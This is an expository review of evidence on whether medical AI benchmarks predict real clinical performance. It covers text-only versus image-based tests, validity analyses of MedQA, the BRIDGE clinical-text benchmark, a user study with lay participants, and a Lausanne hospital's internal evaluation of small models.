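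An electrocardiogram (ECG) traces the heart's electrical activity. ST elevation, a change in the shape of the tracing, often means an artery is blocked and doctors should open it immediately. Troponin is a protein that leaks from damaged heart muscle. A chest X-ray can reveal other causes of chest pain, such as a collapsed lung. It may also show a widened shadow in the middle of the chest, a possible sign of a torn aorta. Blood thinners help in a heart attack but could kill a patient with a torn aorta.

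The first troponin result, 11, is normal at this hospital, where the limit is 20. Repeat tests give 38 after an hour and 160 after three. The rise, together with the pain and the ECG, points to a heart attack. A steady 38 would better fit a long-term condition such as kidney disease.

| Data | Decision | What a text-only test can score |
|---|---|---|
| History in the note | Does the pain suggest a heart attack? | Nearly all of it, apart from how ill the patient looks |
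| ECG | Does an artery need opening now? | What to do about a written reading, but not the reading itself |
| Troponin series | Is heart muscle suffering damage now? | All of it, if the text includes every value and its time |
| Chest X-ray | Is there another cause? | What to do about a reported finding, but not spotting it |
| Earlier records | Are the ECG changes new? | Only what the note mentions |

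The label "text-only" can mislead, because a series of troponin results can be written out as text without losing information. *Large Language Models as Unified Multimodal Learners for Clinical Prediction* (2026) describes turning structured clinical data into sentences for a language model. The model then receives only text, but that text includes information that staff did not write in the notes.

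An ECG is much harder to write out. A ten-second tracing with 12 leads, sampled 500 times a second, contains 60,000 numbers, which the doctor reduces to eight words in the note. Those words already include the doctor's judgment that there is no ST elevation and, as "new" implies, a comparison with an older tracing, so a model that reads the note doesn't have to make either one itself.

Suppose that a system reads ECGs correctly 85% of the time and, given a correct reading, makes the right decision 95% of the time. If every misreading leads to a wrong decision, the system is right for

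0.85 × 0.95 ≈ 81%

of patients. A test that supplies the correct reading as text would give it 95%.

### Hager's test with abdominal pain

Hager, Jungmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation and mitigation of the limitations of large language models*, built a test that is much closer to clinical practice than an exam question but still supplies scans as text. They selected 2,400 MIMIC patients with abdominal pain who had appendicitis, pancreatitis, cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder) or diverticulitis (inflamed pouches in the bowel). The model starts with the history of the illness and can then request a physical examination, laboratory tests and imaging, step by step, until it is ready to give a diagnosis and treatment plan.

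The team first had to remove the answers from the records. They excluded patients whose history already named the disease and replaced any remaining mentions with blanks. They kept only the "findings" section of each radiology report, because other sections, such as the conclusions, often contained the radiologist's diagnosis.

The findings still contain a good deal of interpretation. For appendicitis, 791 of 957 radiology reports directly stated that the appendix was dilated, enlarged or filled with fluid. A model therefore has to know what a swollen appendix means but doesn't have to find one on a scan.

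Hager and colleagues also kept only the first result of each laboratory test, to simulate a patient before treatment. That rule would be a poor choice for the man with chest pain, because it would keep his normal troponin of 11 and discard the later values of 38 and 160.

Because of MIMIC's data rules, the team did not test commercial models through APIs and instead used Meta's Llama 2 and models derived from it. With all the information supplied at the start, the three general-purpose models were right in 59% to 68% of cases. When the models had to request the information, their accuracy fell to between 46% and 55%. Four doctors also diagnosed 80 of the patients from the full information. Those still in training averaged 87.5%, and a more senior doctor scored 92.5%.

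The models did badly even when given the radiologist's findings, so the lack of images can't explain their failures. Given a laboratory result and its normal range, Llama 2 Chat classified only 26.5% of low results as low. The models also typically did best when given one kind of test result instead of all of them. A text-only test was enough to show that these models were unsafe for diagnosing patients autonomously.

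### Newer models on the same kind of case

Those scores are now mainly of historical interest. When Schwethelm and colleagues gave newer models the full information on Hager's cases, Qwen3.6 35B scored 90.4% and Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 88.7%. Even Qwen3.5 2B, about one thirty-fifth the size of the Llama 2 model, scored 82.0%.

The best of these scores are in the same range as the doctors' in 2024, but this doesn't show that the models are as good, because appendicitis, the easiest diagnosis, makes up 40% of all the cases but only 25% of the 80 that the doctors saw. *Uncertainty-Guided Latent Diagnostic Trajectory Learning for Sequential Clinical Diagnosis* (2026) reports a higher score, 95.6%, for GPT-4o on the same four diseases, but its prompt listed them, which is easier than Hager's open question.

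Schwethelm and colleagues also built a larger test in which models request information. It has 10,000 cases, 730 of them heart attacks, and covers 19 diagnoses. The prompt lists the possible diagnoses. The larger models scored between 82% and 88%, while Qwen3.5 2B scored 51.3%. The small model often repeated requests or made malformed ones, so it was apparently much worse at gathering evidence than at reading evidence doctors had already gathered.

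The man with chest pain would fit into this test. Gemini 3.5 Flash used the tool for ECGs and similar studies in 99.6% of the heart attack cases, and was usually right to do so. The tool returned a clinician's written result, so the test measures whether a model requests an ECG when one is needed and whether it can use the reading, but not whether it can read the tracing.

Ferber and colleagues adapted Hager's method for MIRA, a system that questions a simulated patient, orders tests and prescribes treatment in a mock EHR. MIRA was right on 87.8% of 311 MIMIC cases covering eight diseases, compared with 78.1% for board-certified physicians. The radiology results again came from reports, and the laboratory results were the first from the initial 24 hours.

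The physicians worked with the same information as MIRA. This made the comparison even in one sense, but it kept them from using things they normally rely on, such as seeing the patient and the scan itself. Their score of 78.1% may therefore underestimate how well they diagnose at the bedside. The simulated patient took its answers from the history in the discharge summary, and Ferber and colleagues acknowledge that these answers may be more orderly than the speech of real emergency patients.

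*Emulating Clinician Cognition via Self-Evolving Deep Clinical Research* (2026) still uses the text-only format, testing a diagnostic system on Hager's 2,400 cases with the imaging reports supplied as text.

### Taking the picture away

Adding images to a benchmark doesn't guarantee that it tests image reading, because a model may work out the answer from the wording of the question or remember it from training. One check is to ask the same questions without the images.

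Gu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Readiness*, did this at Microsoft Research with 743 questions from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM) and 1,141 from *JAMA*. Each question pairs a short case with one or more medical images. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | NEJM, with images | NEJM, text only | JAMA, with images | JAMA, text only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 86.6 | 82.9 |
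| OpenAI o3 | 80.9 | 67.0 | 84.8 | 82.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0 | 65.0 | 84.8 | 74.9 |
| GPT-4o | 66.9 | 37.3 | 69.9 | 68.9 |

Clinicians who rated the benchmarks judged that JAMA's questions require substantial reasoning but are mostly solvable from the text. The questions may still be good ones about diagnosis, but GPT-5's score of 86.6% is little evidence that it can read a scan, because it scores nearly as well without one.

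Gu and colleagues picked 175 NEJM questions that clinicians agreed nobody could answer without the image. GPT-5 scored 66.3% with the images and 37.7% without them, compared with 20% for random guessing. Without the images, GPT-4o usually refused to answer, which is what doctors should want, and so scored only 3.4%.

GPT-5 seems to have relied partly on how the original answer options related to one another. When the team replaced all four wrong options with options from unrelated questions, its text-only score fell to 20%. Memorisation could explain some of GPT-5's success, since many of the questions are online, but a model that had only memorised the answers should still have recognised them after the change.

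In another experiment, Gu and colleagues took 40 questions and swapped each image for one that matched a wrong option, making that option correct. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 51.7%. They attribute the drop to brittle reliance on learned links between images and answers, though they acknowledge that the new images may have been harder to interpret. But GPT-5 must still have used many of the new images, because a model that ignored them would have kept giving the old answers and scored close to zero.

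### How much a model keeps without images

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) removed the images from six benchmarks, three of them medical or biological. Four leading models of the time kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy on average.

That ratio sounds worse than it is, because guessing also gets some questions right. One of the benchmarks, VQA-RAD, consists of yes-or-no questions about radiology images. If a model scores 70% on such questions with the images, tossing a coin would "keep" 50/70, or 71%, of its accuracy. A fairer measure subtracts the accuracy expected from guessing, *c*, from both scores:

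(accuracy without images − *c*) / (accuracy with images − *c*).

On the 175 questions that need an image, GPT-5's simple ratio is 37.7 / 66.3, or 57%, and its corrected ratio is (37.7 − 20) / (66.3 − 20), or 38%.

A model can score high on ReXVQA, a benchmark of questions about chest X-rays, without being able to read an X-ray. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only model on 572,952 of the benchmark's questions, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat every leading model they compared it with and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average, though it had the advantage of training on the same style of question.

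The team proposes cleaning benchmarks by removing every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without the image. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of 2,000 medical questions with images, this left 514. It would be wrong to conclude that three quarters of the questions are answerable from text. With five options, three models guessing independently would get at least one correct answer on

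1 − 0.8³ ≈ 49%

of questions, and the cleaning would remove those too.

Cleaning changed the ranking of models on two of three benchmarks. On MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 went from 0.4 points behind Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2 points ahead, which is within random error for 514 questions. Gemini 3 Pro led by more than 10 points both before and after cleaning. It had answered 78% of the full set correctly with images and 38% without them, so the images evidently contributed a great deal to its score.

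Asadi and colleagues also asked models about images they had not attached. When asked to describe and diagnose a missing ECG, Gemini 3 Pro often invented one, and ST-elevation heart attack was among its most common diagnoses. If the ECG of the man with chest pain failed to upload, such a model could recommend an urgent procedure based on a tracing it never received. A test made only of notes would not reveal this fault. The models date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

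### Comparing notes, numbers and images

Removing an image from a question shows whether the question needs it. Researchers can find out how much each modality contributes to a prediction by giving a system different combinations of data on the same patients. *A General Multimodal Probing Framework for Data Fusion and Prediction* (2026), for example, converts all the data into text, then compares structured values alone, discharge notes alone and the two together.

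*Benchmarking Foundation Models with Multimodal Public Electronic Health Records* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) also included images. It used MIMIC-IV data from patients' first 24 hours in intensive care to predict which of them would die in hospital. Its main measure, AUROC, is the probability that the system assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. Guessing scores 0.5, and a perfect system scores 1. The table shows the best result for each combination.

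| Data | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Demographics and vital signs | 0.878 |
| With chest X-rays added | 0.880 |
| With radiology reports added | 0.894 |
| With both added | 0.892 |

The X-rays added almost nothing, and the reports added a little. The image is still necessary even when a report is available, because a radiologist had to look at it to write the report. Yu and colleagues also suggest that missing data or a poor method of combining the modalities may have lowered the result with both.

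How much an X-ray or ECG adds also depends on the task. Blood pressure, breathing and age already reflect a patient's overall risk of death, so the details of an X-ray may add little. But the decision to open a blocked artery can depend on a small change in an ECG. The study therefore supports leaving out X-rays when predicting deaths in intensive care with these methods, but provides little evidence about tasks where the answer depends mainly on the image.

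### When text is enough

Text is the natural input for many hospital tasks. Coders in American hospitals assign billing codes from what clinicians have documented, and they are not allowed to diagnose a patient from an X-ray. Adding X-rays to a benchmark for coding, finding drug names in notes or condensing long discharge summaries would make it less realistic. Asadi and colleagues state that their findings do not refute models' abilities on text tasks.

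Text-only datasets can be incomplete tests even of tasks that seem to need only text. Srirag and colleagues point out that tests of software for summarising consultations assume clean transcripts, with complete sentences and correct speaker labels. In an emergency department, the software would have to handle interruptions and speech recognition errors. Tests of triage, deciding how urgently a patient needs care, often use notes that staff wrote or completed later. These notes contain facts that the triage nurse did not have, which inflates the scores.

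A text-only test misleads when people draw a wider conclusion than it supports. Ferber and colleagues have good evidence that MIRA can diagnose eight diseases from written histories, written findings and early laboratory results more accurately than physicians given the same material. To show that MIRA diagnoses emergency patients better than physicians do, a study would have to let the physicians examine the patients and look at the scans. Ferber and colleagues call for studies in real hospitals.

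Gu and colleagues recommend choosing benchmarks to match the intended use, so the same diagnostic system can need different tests in different hospitals. If a radiologist reports on every scan before the software runs, written findings are a realistic input. In a small hospital where nobody reads overnight X-rays until morning, the software has to be tested on the X-rays themselves.

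## Whether benchmark scores predict performance on real patient records

A hospital choosing a language model can rarely test every candidate on its own records, so it starts with published scores. Psychologists have long had a similar problem, because they can't observe intelligence or depression directly and have to infer them from tests. Their validity theory explains when such inferences are justified, and Alaa and colleagues apply it to medical benchmarks.

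### Content, criterion and construct validity

Their running example is the Beck Depression Inventory, a multiple-choice questionnaire from the 1960s that measures how severe a patient's depression is.

Content validity is how fully a test's items cover what it is meant to measure. A 1982 study compared a depression inventory with the nine diagnostic criteria for depression then in use. The inventory covered six well and two partly (changes in sleep and in eating), but had nothing on agitation. A medical benchmark's content validity depends on how well its patients, documents and tasks represent the target population.

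Criterion validity is the degree to which a test's scores predict an outcome outside the test. For the inventory, the outcome could be a psychiatrist's diagnosis made at about the same time, or a suicide attempt years later. For MedQA, a benchmark of medical licensing exam questions, the outcome could be accuracy on real patients.

Construct validity is the degree to which differences in test scores reflect differences in the trait or ability the test is said to measure. Scores on a depression inventory, for example, should rise and fall with other measures of depression and have little to do with unrelated traits, such as reading ability. If MedQA measures medical knowledge, models with more medical knowledge should score higher, and skill at multiple-choice tests should make little difference.

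The psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity in 1955 for traits with no agreed measurable definition. In 1989 Samuel Messick argued that content and criterion validity are evidence for construct validity, and that researchers validate a particular interpretation or use of a score rather than the test itself. On this view, it makes little sense to ask whether MedQA is valid in general, because a score of 90% could be good evidence that a model knows the facts in American medical exams but poor evidence that it can diagnose a patient on a ward.

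### MedQA questions matched to hospital notes

Alaa and colleagues tested MedQA's criterion validity on records from a large academic medical center. They translated the correct answer to each question, either a drug or a diagnosis, into a standard medical code. For each question, they then found ten progress notes in which a doctor had listed the same drug or diagnosis in the assessment and plan section.

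The table shows results for seven models, in percent. The last column is calculated from the other three, because a model's overall accuracy on the notes is a weighted average of its accuracy after right and after wrong exam answers. PMY MedLlama, for example, was right on 75% of exam questions, 36% of all notes, and 45% of notes matched to questions it got right. If *x* is its accuracy on notes matched to questions it got wrong, then 0.36 = 0.75 × 0.45 + 0.25*x*, so *x* is 0.09. This assumes every question counts equally, and rounding in the published figures could shift the results by a few points.

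| Model | MedQA | Notes | Notes, after a right exam answer | Notes, after a wrong exam answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PMY MedLlama | 75 | 36 | 45 | 9 |
| GPT-4 | 71 | 28 | 29 | 26 |
| JSL MedLlama | 61 | 37 | 49 | 18 |
| Chimera Llama | 60 | 45 | 48 | 41 |
| Biomerge | 57 | 36 | 49 | 19 |
| Llama 3 | 54 | 48 | 56 | 39 |
| Orpomed | 49 | 24 | 38 | 11 |

The paper reports a "modest correlation" between the two kinds of accuracy, but the correlation across the seven models is about −0.06, practically zero. With so few models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.78 to 0.73. Leaving out GPT-4 raises the correlation to 0.18, while leaving out only Orpomed lowers it to −0.68. The results are therefore compatible with MedQA scores ranking the models quite well or in roughly the reverse order.

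Alaa and colleagues also argue that answering an exam question correctly hardly improves a model's chances on the matching notes, since the third column is not much higher than the second. This comparison understates the effect, because a model's overall accuracy already includes the notes that match its right answers. For four of the seven models, accuracy on the matching notes is at least 27 points higher when the exam answer was right than when it was wrong. MedQA seems better at predicting which topics a given model will handle well than which model a hospital should choose.

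MedQA could rank models perfectly even if real cases are harder. If every model scored exactly 30 points lower on patient notes than on MedQA, the correlation between the two sets of scores would be 1. Some researchers would expect that, if MedQA's criterion validity were perfect, models that answered an exam question correctly would approach 100% accuracy on the notes, but a perfect correlation doesn't require this.

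GPT-4's result is hard to interpret because it often gave no answer on the notes. If it answered only 60% of the cases and the rest counted as wrong, its accuracy on those it answered would be 28/60, or 47%, about the same as Llama 3's overall. The missing answers would still matter to a hospital, but they may reflect how GPT-4 handled the request more than its medical knowledge. The paper's text also ranks GPT-4 first on MedQA, but its table puts PMY MedLlama four points ahead.

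The matching was also crude. An exam question about which diuretic can damage hearing, with the answer furosemide, could be matched to notes about patients who took the drug for heart failure. Alaa and colleagues acknowledge that a shared answer may be a poor measure of clinical similarity.

The notes also came without answer options, which probably explains much of the drop in accuracy. On average, the models scored 61% on MedQA and 36% on the notes. With four options, a model that knew 48% of the answers and guessed the rest would score

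0.48 + 0.52 / 4 = 61%.

Lucky guesses could therefore account for about 13 of the 25 points. Consistent with this, all the models scored lower on MedQA when the team added more answer options.

Differences in content could explain the remaining drop. The team used software to count the medical concepts in MedQA's cases and in real notes, and sorted both into 15 kinds of clinical situation. MedQA had too many questions about diagnosis and too few about treatment, and the notes contained far more concepts per case.

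All seven models are now obsolete, so a hospital cannot use their accuracy to judge current ones. The doubt about MedQA is still relevant because developers continue to publish scores on it. The leading models also now do so well on MedQA that their scores barely differ.

### A wider comparison with a weaker criterion

In *Questioning Our Questions*, Kim and Yoon (2025) collected 702 evaluations of 85 language models from 168 published studies and checked whether models that scored higher on MedQA also did better in those studies. The average rank correlation was 0.59. Kendall's tau was 0.52, so roughly three out of four pairs of models ranked in the same order on MedQA as in the studies.

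Kim and Yoon call the studies' results "real-world clinical performance", but few of them involved patient records. Clinical vignettes supplied 39% of the evaluations, quizzes 23% and board exams 16%, and two thirds of all the evaluations were multiple-choice. For the most part, then, the study measures how well one exam predicts others. MedQA's correlation was 0.76 with results on board exams and 0.54 with results on vignettes. It also varied by task:

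| Task | Correlation with MedQA | Number of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing treatment | 0.80 | 5 |
| Clinical knowledge | 0.70 | 25 |
| Diagnosis | 0.70 | 26 |
| Answering patients | 0.52 | 7 |
| Overall management | 0.48 | 14 |
| Extracting information from text | 0.28 | 13 |

Of these tasks, information extraction is the most similar to reading a hospital note, and it has the lowest correlation. The correlations are imprecise because studies tested fewer than four models per task on average. With three models, a rank correlation can only be 1, 0.5, −0.5 or −1. Kim and Yoon also estimated the roughly 42% of medical benchmark scores that were missing, using each model's other scores.

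The study's results also raise a problem with MedQA's construct validity, because much of the variation in its scores may reflect how capable a model is in general. Scores on GSM8K, a set of math word problems for schoolchildren, had a correlation of 0.54 with the clinical results, and scores on HumanEval, a programming test, had a correlation of 0.52. Both are nearly as high as MedQA's 0.59. On average, MedQA scores also correlated more strongly with scores on general benchmarks (0.87) than with scores on other medical ones (0.81). Some overlap is natural because doctors need general reasoning too, but a hospital that already knows which models are strongest overall may learn little more from MedQA.

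The two studies report correlations of 0.59 and −0.06, but these may not conflict, because the interval around the second includes the first and the studies used different criteria. Both results are consistent with MedQA scores predicting performance on other exams fairly well and performance on work with clinical text much less well, though the evidence about clinical text is limited.

### BRIDGE and the 47-point gap

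One way around the problem is to test models directly on clinical text. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) builds on the 2024 census of clinical text to assemble 87 tasks from 59 datasets in nine languages. The tasks include extracting drug names, predicting deaths, assigning billing codes and summarising hospital stays. The team ran 95 models on 138,472 test items. A model's overall score is its average across the 87 tasks, each scored from 0 to 100.

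When models received only instructions, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored highest, at 44.8. After the study appeared in *Nature Biomedical Engineering*, Mass General Brigham's *New Benchmark Evaluates AI for Everyday Patient Care* contrasted this with a score of 92 on medical exams, and Medical Economics (2026) repeated the comparison in June. Readers could easily take the comparison to mean that a model that knows medicine understands less than half of what doctors write.

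The average conceals very different results. The public leaderboard, Harvard Medical School and Brigham and Women's Hospital's *BRIDGE (Benchmarking Large Language Models for Understanding Real-world Clinical Practice Text)* (2025), lists scores for each task. These are some for gemma-4-31B-it, the leading model there without examples:

| Task | Score |
|---|---|
| Diagnosis from MIMIC-IV records | 93.0 |
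| Judging whether a statement follows from a clinical note (MedNLI) | 88.4 |
| Marking problems, tests and treatments (2010 i2b2 notes) | 49.7 |
| Summarising a hospital stay (MIMIC-IV) | 18.2 |
| Answering patients' questions online (HealthCareMagic) | 14.7 |
| Assigning diagnosis codes to Spanish text (CodiEsp) | 13.0 |

The model's low scores are on tasks that require output in a particular form. If unfamiliar clinical language were the main problem, the model should have struggled with the MIMIC diagnosis task too. In the comparison of American and Pakistani notes, much older models such as ClinicalBERT scored over 80 on the 2010 i2b2 notes because they had trained on the dataset's own labels, and had probably learned which words the annotators included in each one. The scoring rules may differ, but it's hard to believe that ClinicalBERT understands clinical notes better than a language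 model from 2026.

The score for summaries also barely distinguishes good models from bad ones. Meditron-7B came near the bottom of the leaderboard even with five worked examples, yet it scored 16.5 on summarising hospital stays, compared with 18.2 for the leading model without examples. A summary can be accurate and still differ from the one the hospital's doctor wrote, so a low score is weak evidence of poor understanding.

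When Wu and colleagues added five randomly chosen solved examples for each task to the prompt, 91 of the 95 models improved, and the best score rose from 44.8 to 55.5. A model can learn from five examples how long an answer should be and what the annotators counted as a drug name, but it cannot learn much medicine. Asking models to reason step by step, which might have helped with hard medical problems, generally did not raise scores.

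The exam score of 92 and the BRIDGE score of 44.8 also have different floors and ceilings. Random guessing scores 25% on an exam with four options and close to zero on many extraction tasks. A good doctor could score nearly 100 on an exam, but not on a task that scores summaries by how closely they resemble a colleague's. The 47-point gap therefore doesn't measure how much accuracy a model loses on real records.

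BRIDGE also includes text from outside hospital records. Nineteen of its 87 tasks use online consultations between patients and doctors, and others use published case reports. All three Norwegian tasks come from NorSynthClinical, the family histories that a cardiologist invented, and one German task uses GraSSCo's rewritten documents.

Newer models have been slow to appear on the BRIDGE leaderboard. The April 2026 update brought the total to 107 models, but the best zero-shot score rose only to 46.7. The leading entries include none of the strongest models of late 2026, perhaps partly because of restrictions on sending gated notes to commercial models. BRIDGE therefore doesn't show how well the best current models read clinical text. The best score has risen slowly while models have improved quickly, which probably has more to do with output conventions than with medicine.

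### When people use the model

A benchmark usually tests a model by itself, but patients and doctors have to ask it questions and decide what to do with the answers. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne et al., 2026) reports a randomised experiment on this interaction with 1,298 adults in the UK. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios in which someone falls ill at home, such as a sudden severe headache, and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

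Participants read a scenario as if it were happening to them. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions they had considered. Some had to consult GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, while a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and websites they trusted.

When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition compared with those participants, which implies a rate of a little under half.

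The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of the conversations, so about 26 points of the gap arose before participants had a useful suggestion to consider. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the participant's first message left out necessary details. The models were also inconsistent. When two users described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, the models told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

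Accuracy fell by at least another 34 points between the conversation and the final answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were correct, and participants were hardly better than the models at identifying the correct ones. The drop is partly a failure of the models, because a list of mostly wrong possibilities is little help to someone without medical training.

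The gap of about 60 points applies only to naming conditions, and the scoring may have widened it. An answer counted as correct if it included any condition on the doctors' list. Participants named 1.3 conditions on average, so a model that listed several would have had more chances of a match. The models alone chose the right course of action, which matters more to a patient, in 56.3% of cases, and the people using them did so in at most 44.2%, a gap of at least 12 points. Participants with a model did about as well on this measure as the control group.

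The researchers picked 236 questions about the conditions in the ten scenarios from MedQA, a standard test, and compared each model's score on them with its users' results. The two were largely uncorrelated, and in several cases a model scored over 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20%.

Simulated patients played by a language model did not predict the real participants' performance much better. They named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, far more often than the real participants, and their scores across scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. Their answers also varied too little. When the same scenario was run ten times with the same model, the choice of action was nearly always right every time or wrong every time.

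The participants were not patients, and the study used no patient records. Someone with a real headache can answer follow-up questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, but may also be too frightened to describe their symptoms clearly. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. The experiment is still good evidence that a model's high score when tested alone does not guarantee that people will benefit from using it.

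### The argument about unstated assumptions

Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026) used this experiment in *Healthcare benchmarks are only as good as their assumptions* to illustrate their argument that benchmark scores differ from performance in use because benchmarks rely on unstated assumptions. Some assumptions are about the task, such as that users write complete questions, and designers can fix these by changing the benchmark. Others are about the outcome, such as that users will follow a correct answer, and testing these requires observing what people do.

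To measure each assumption's share, they relaxed one at a time:

| Test | Accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' complete descriptions, one message | 95% | |
| Participants' own descriptions, one message | 83% | 12 points |
| Participants' full conversations | 64% | 19 points |
| Participants' final answers | 34% | 30 points |

About half of the gap therefore comes from the outcome assumption, which no change to the questions could remove. This split is approximate. The team's paper, *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, acknowledges that the size of each drop can depend on the order of the steps and that the numbers may not apply elsewhere. The last step also combines everything the first two don't explain, including any effect of how many conditions people listed.

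The paper gives another example of an outcome assumption, from a 2026 study by Abaluck and colleagues. Health workers who test patients for conditions such as malaria liked the notes they wrote with a language model's help, and the model led them to reconsider which tests to order. But they did not get better at giving tests to the patients who needed them, so evaluators who relied on the workers' opinions would have judged the model a success.

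Raman and colleagues propose that every benchmark come with a "BenchmarkCard", a short form that records who wrote the questions, whether the questions contain all the necessary information, and whether the test treats the model's output as the final decision. A hospital could compare the form with how it plans to use the model. The idea is sensible and would take little effort, but nobody has yet shown that it changes which models hospitals choose, and the form can only record assumptions its designers thought to ask about.

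### Telling the causes apart

A low score on real records, or in real use, can have at least four causes that need different remedies. For example, more representative notes will not help if the problem is the scoring rule. To isolate a cause, an evaluator has to change one factor and keep the rest the same.

| Cause | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | Tidy cases against real notes, with the same question and scoring |
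| Format or scoring | The same cases with and without answer options or worked examples |
| Contamination | Published questions against new ones of the same kind and difficulty |
| Human use | The same cases with the model alone and with a person using it |

Most of the studies changed several things at once. Alaa and colleagues went from tidy cases with answer options to real notes without any. Suppose that a model's accuracy in all four combinations were:

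| | With options | Without options |
|---|---|---|
| Tidy case | 90% | 75% |
| Real note | 80% | 60% |

A study that measured only the first and last of these would find a 30-point drop but could not separate the effect of the notes from that of the format. Even with all four figures, the split depends on which change comes first. Switching to real notes lowers the score by 10 points if the answer options stay and by 15 if they have already been removed. The style of the notes therefore accounts for 10 to 15 points of this model's drop, and the format accounts for the rest.

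Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, affects the exam score rather than the result on private records. If a model has memorised a share *q* of the questions and has a true accuracy of *a* on the rest, its expected score is

*q* + (1 − *q*)*a*.

MedQA has been public for years, so developers can train on its questions by accident or on purpose. A model with a true accuracy of 80% that has memorised half of the questions scores 90%, and would beat an uncontaminated model with 88% accuracy. Five of the seven models that Alaa and colleagues tested came from the top of a public leaderboard for medical models, and such a leaderboard gives developers a reason to tune their models to exams. This tuning could explain PMY MedLlama's drop from 75% to 36%, but so could the loss of answer options.

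Wu and colleagues checked BRIDGE for contamination and found no sign that most of its tasks were in the models' training data. Contamination would raise BRIDGE scores, so it can't explain why they are low, but it could have contributed to the gap by inflating the exam score of 92. Bean and colleagues avoided the problem by writing new scenarios. The models still got 94.9% of them right, which is good evidence that their medical knowledge was real. The failures in that study came from how people and models exchanged information.

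Unrepresentative data has the least direct evidence of any cause in these studies. None compared tidy cases with real notes while keeping the question and scoring the same. The earlier comparisons between hospitals come closer because they used the same task and often the same model, but differences in labeling may explain part of the loss in performance.

### The case for keeping exams

Exam questions are cheap to use, and anyone can check a published MedQA result by rerunning the test. Despite their criticism, Alaa and colleagues expect benchmarks to remain the easiest way to evaluate new models, because most researchers cannot install a model in a hospital to see whether it helps. Raman and colleagues add that a fixed target lets researchers measure progress consistently.

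Exams can also set a minimum standard. A model that doesn't know which drugs are dangerous in pregnancy won't be safe to use on patient notes either. The matched notes give this some support, since every model did better on notes when it had answered the matching exam question correctly, though for GPT-4 the difference was only about three points.

Licensing exams assess doctors much as benchmarks assess language models, and research has linked doctors' scores to their later professional success. But a candidate who passes has usually spent years examining patients under supervision, so the exam doesn't have to test everything a doctor needs. A language model can pass without any of that experience, so there is no reason to assume its score predicts the same things.

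Nearly all leading models now easily meet the minimum standard, so it is more useful for screening the small models that a hospital can run on its own computers when privacy rules prevent it from sending notes to commercial services. In the matched-notes experiment, such models scored between 49% and 75% on MedQA. A hospital could use an exam to drop the weakest of them, then have its clinicians test the rest on its own notes.

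## Testing on records that cannot be released

A hospital that tests a model on its own notes usually gets a result that fits its patients better than a public benchmark score, but outsiders cannot check it. Anyone can check a result on open data, but the data must first be safe to share, which can mean cutting it as heavily as the Mainz hospital cut its cancer letters.

There are four main ways to run tests on closed records.

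| Arrangement | Who sees the records | Who has the model | Who sees the scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal test | The hospital's staff | The hospital | The hospital, which may publish them |
| Private test set | The holder of the set | The holder, which runs developers' submissions | Usually everyone, on a leaderboard |
| Secure research environment | Approved researchers, inside the environment | The researchers, inside the environment | Everyone, if the researchers publish |
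| Federated evaluation | Each hospital sees only its own | Every participating hospital | Each hospital, then the organisers |

### One hospital's own test

In an internal test, a hospital chooses the tasks, extracts suitable notes, has clinicians label them or judge the output, and runs the models on its own computers. *"Small" Large Language Models in the Hospital* (2026) describes such a test at Lausanne University Hospital in Switzerland.

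Rules barred the team from sending patient data to outside services, so it tested six models with downloadable weights. The models were small by current standards, with 8 to 24 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The server had three older graphics cards with 72 gigabytes of memory in total. The cards could not handle the number format of some models, so the team converted those models to a format that takes twice the memory and moved parts of them to the server's ordinary memory.

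All the patients had consented to research use of their data. The models received instructions in French or English but no worked examples.

| Task | Sample | Best result among the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Finding two planted sentences | 500 discharge letters | F1 of 99.8 |
| Finding names, dates and other identifiers | 3,687 records | F1 of 34 |
| Finding side effects of immunotherapy | 400 discharge letters | F1 of 35 |
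| Translating letters into English | 20 discharge letters | Clinicians satisfied with three models |
| Summarising letters for clinicians | 40 discharge letters | 0.169 on a word-overlap score from 0 to 1 |
| Rewriting letters for patients | 14 discharge letters | No model consistently satisfactory |
| Suggesting diagnoses and treatment | 10 neurology cases | No model satisfactory on any criterion |

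The first task needed no medical knowledge. The team inserted the French for "The dinosaur is called Jackson" and "Jackson is purple" at separate points in half of the letters, then asked the model what colour the dinosaur was. A high score means a model can find and connect two facts in a long letter, but these facts stand out far more than a drug allergy would.

RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model, scored 94 on identifiers and beat all six language models in every category. The hospital had trained it on 3,010 of its own labeled documents, so it had learned the local conventions. One of the language models, Meditron3-8B, gave the patient's name as "John Doe" every time, perhaps because its safety training made it less likely to repeat personal details.

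The translation results suggest that relying on automated scores to save clinicians' time is risky. An automated measure of similarity in meaning ranked Phi4 first and Llama 3.1 fifth, but clinicians were satisfied with Llama 3.1's translations and only neutral about Phi4's. The test used 20 letters, divided among four clinicians, so the order could easily change in a larger test. Still, a hospital that had used only the automated measure would have had no sign of a problem.

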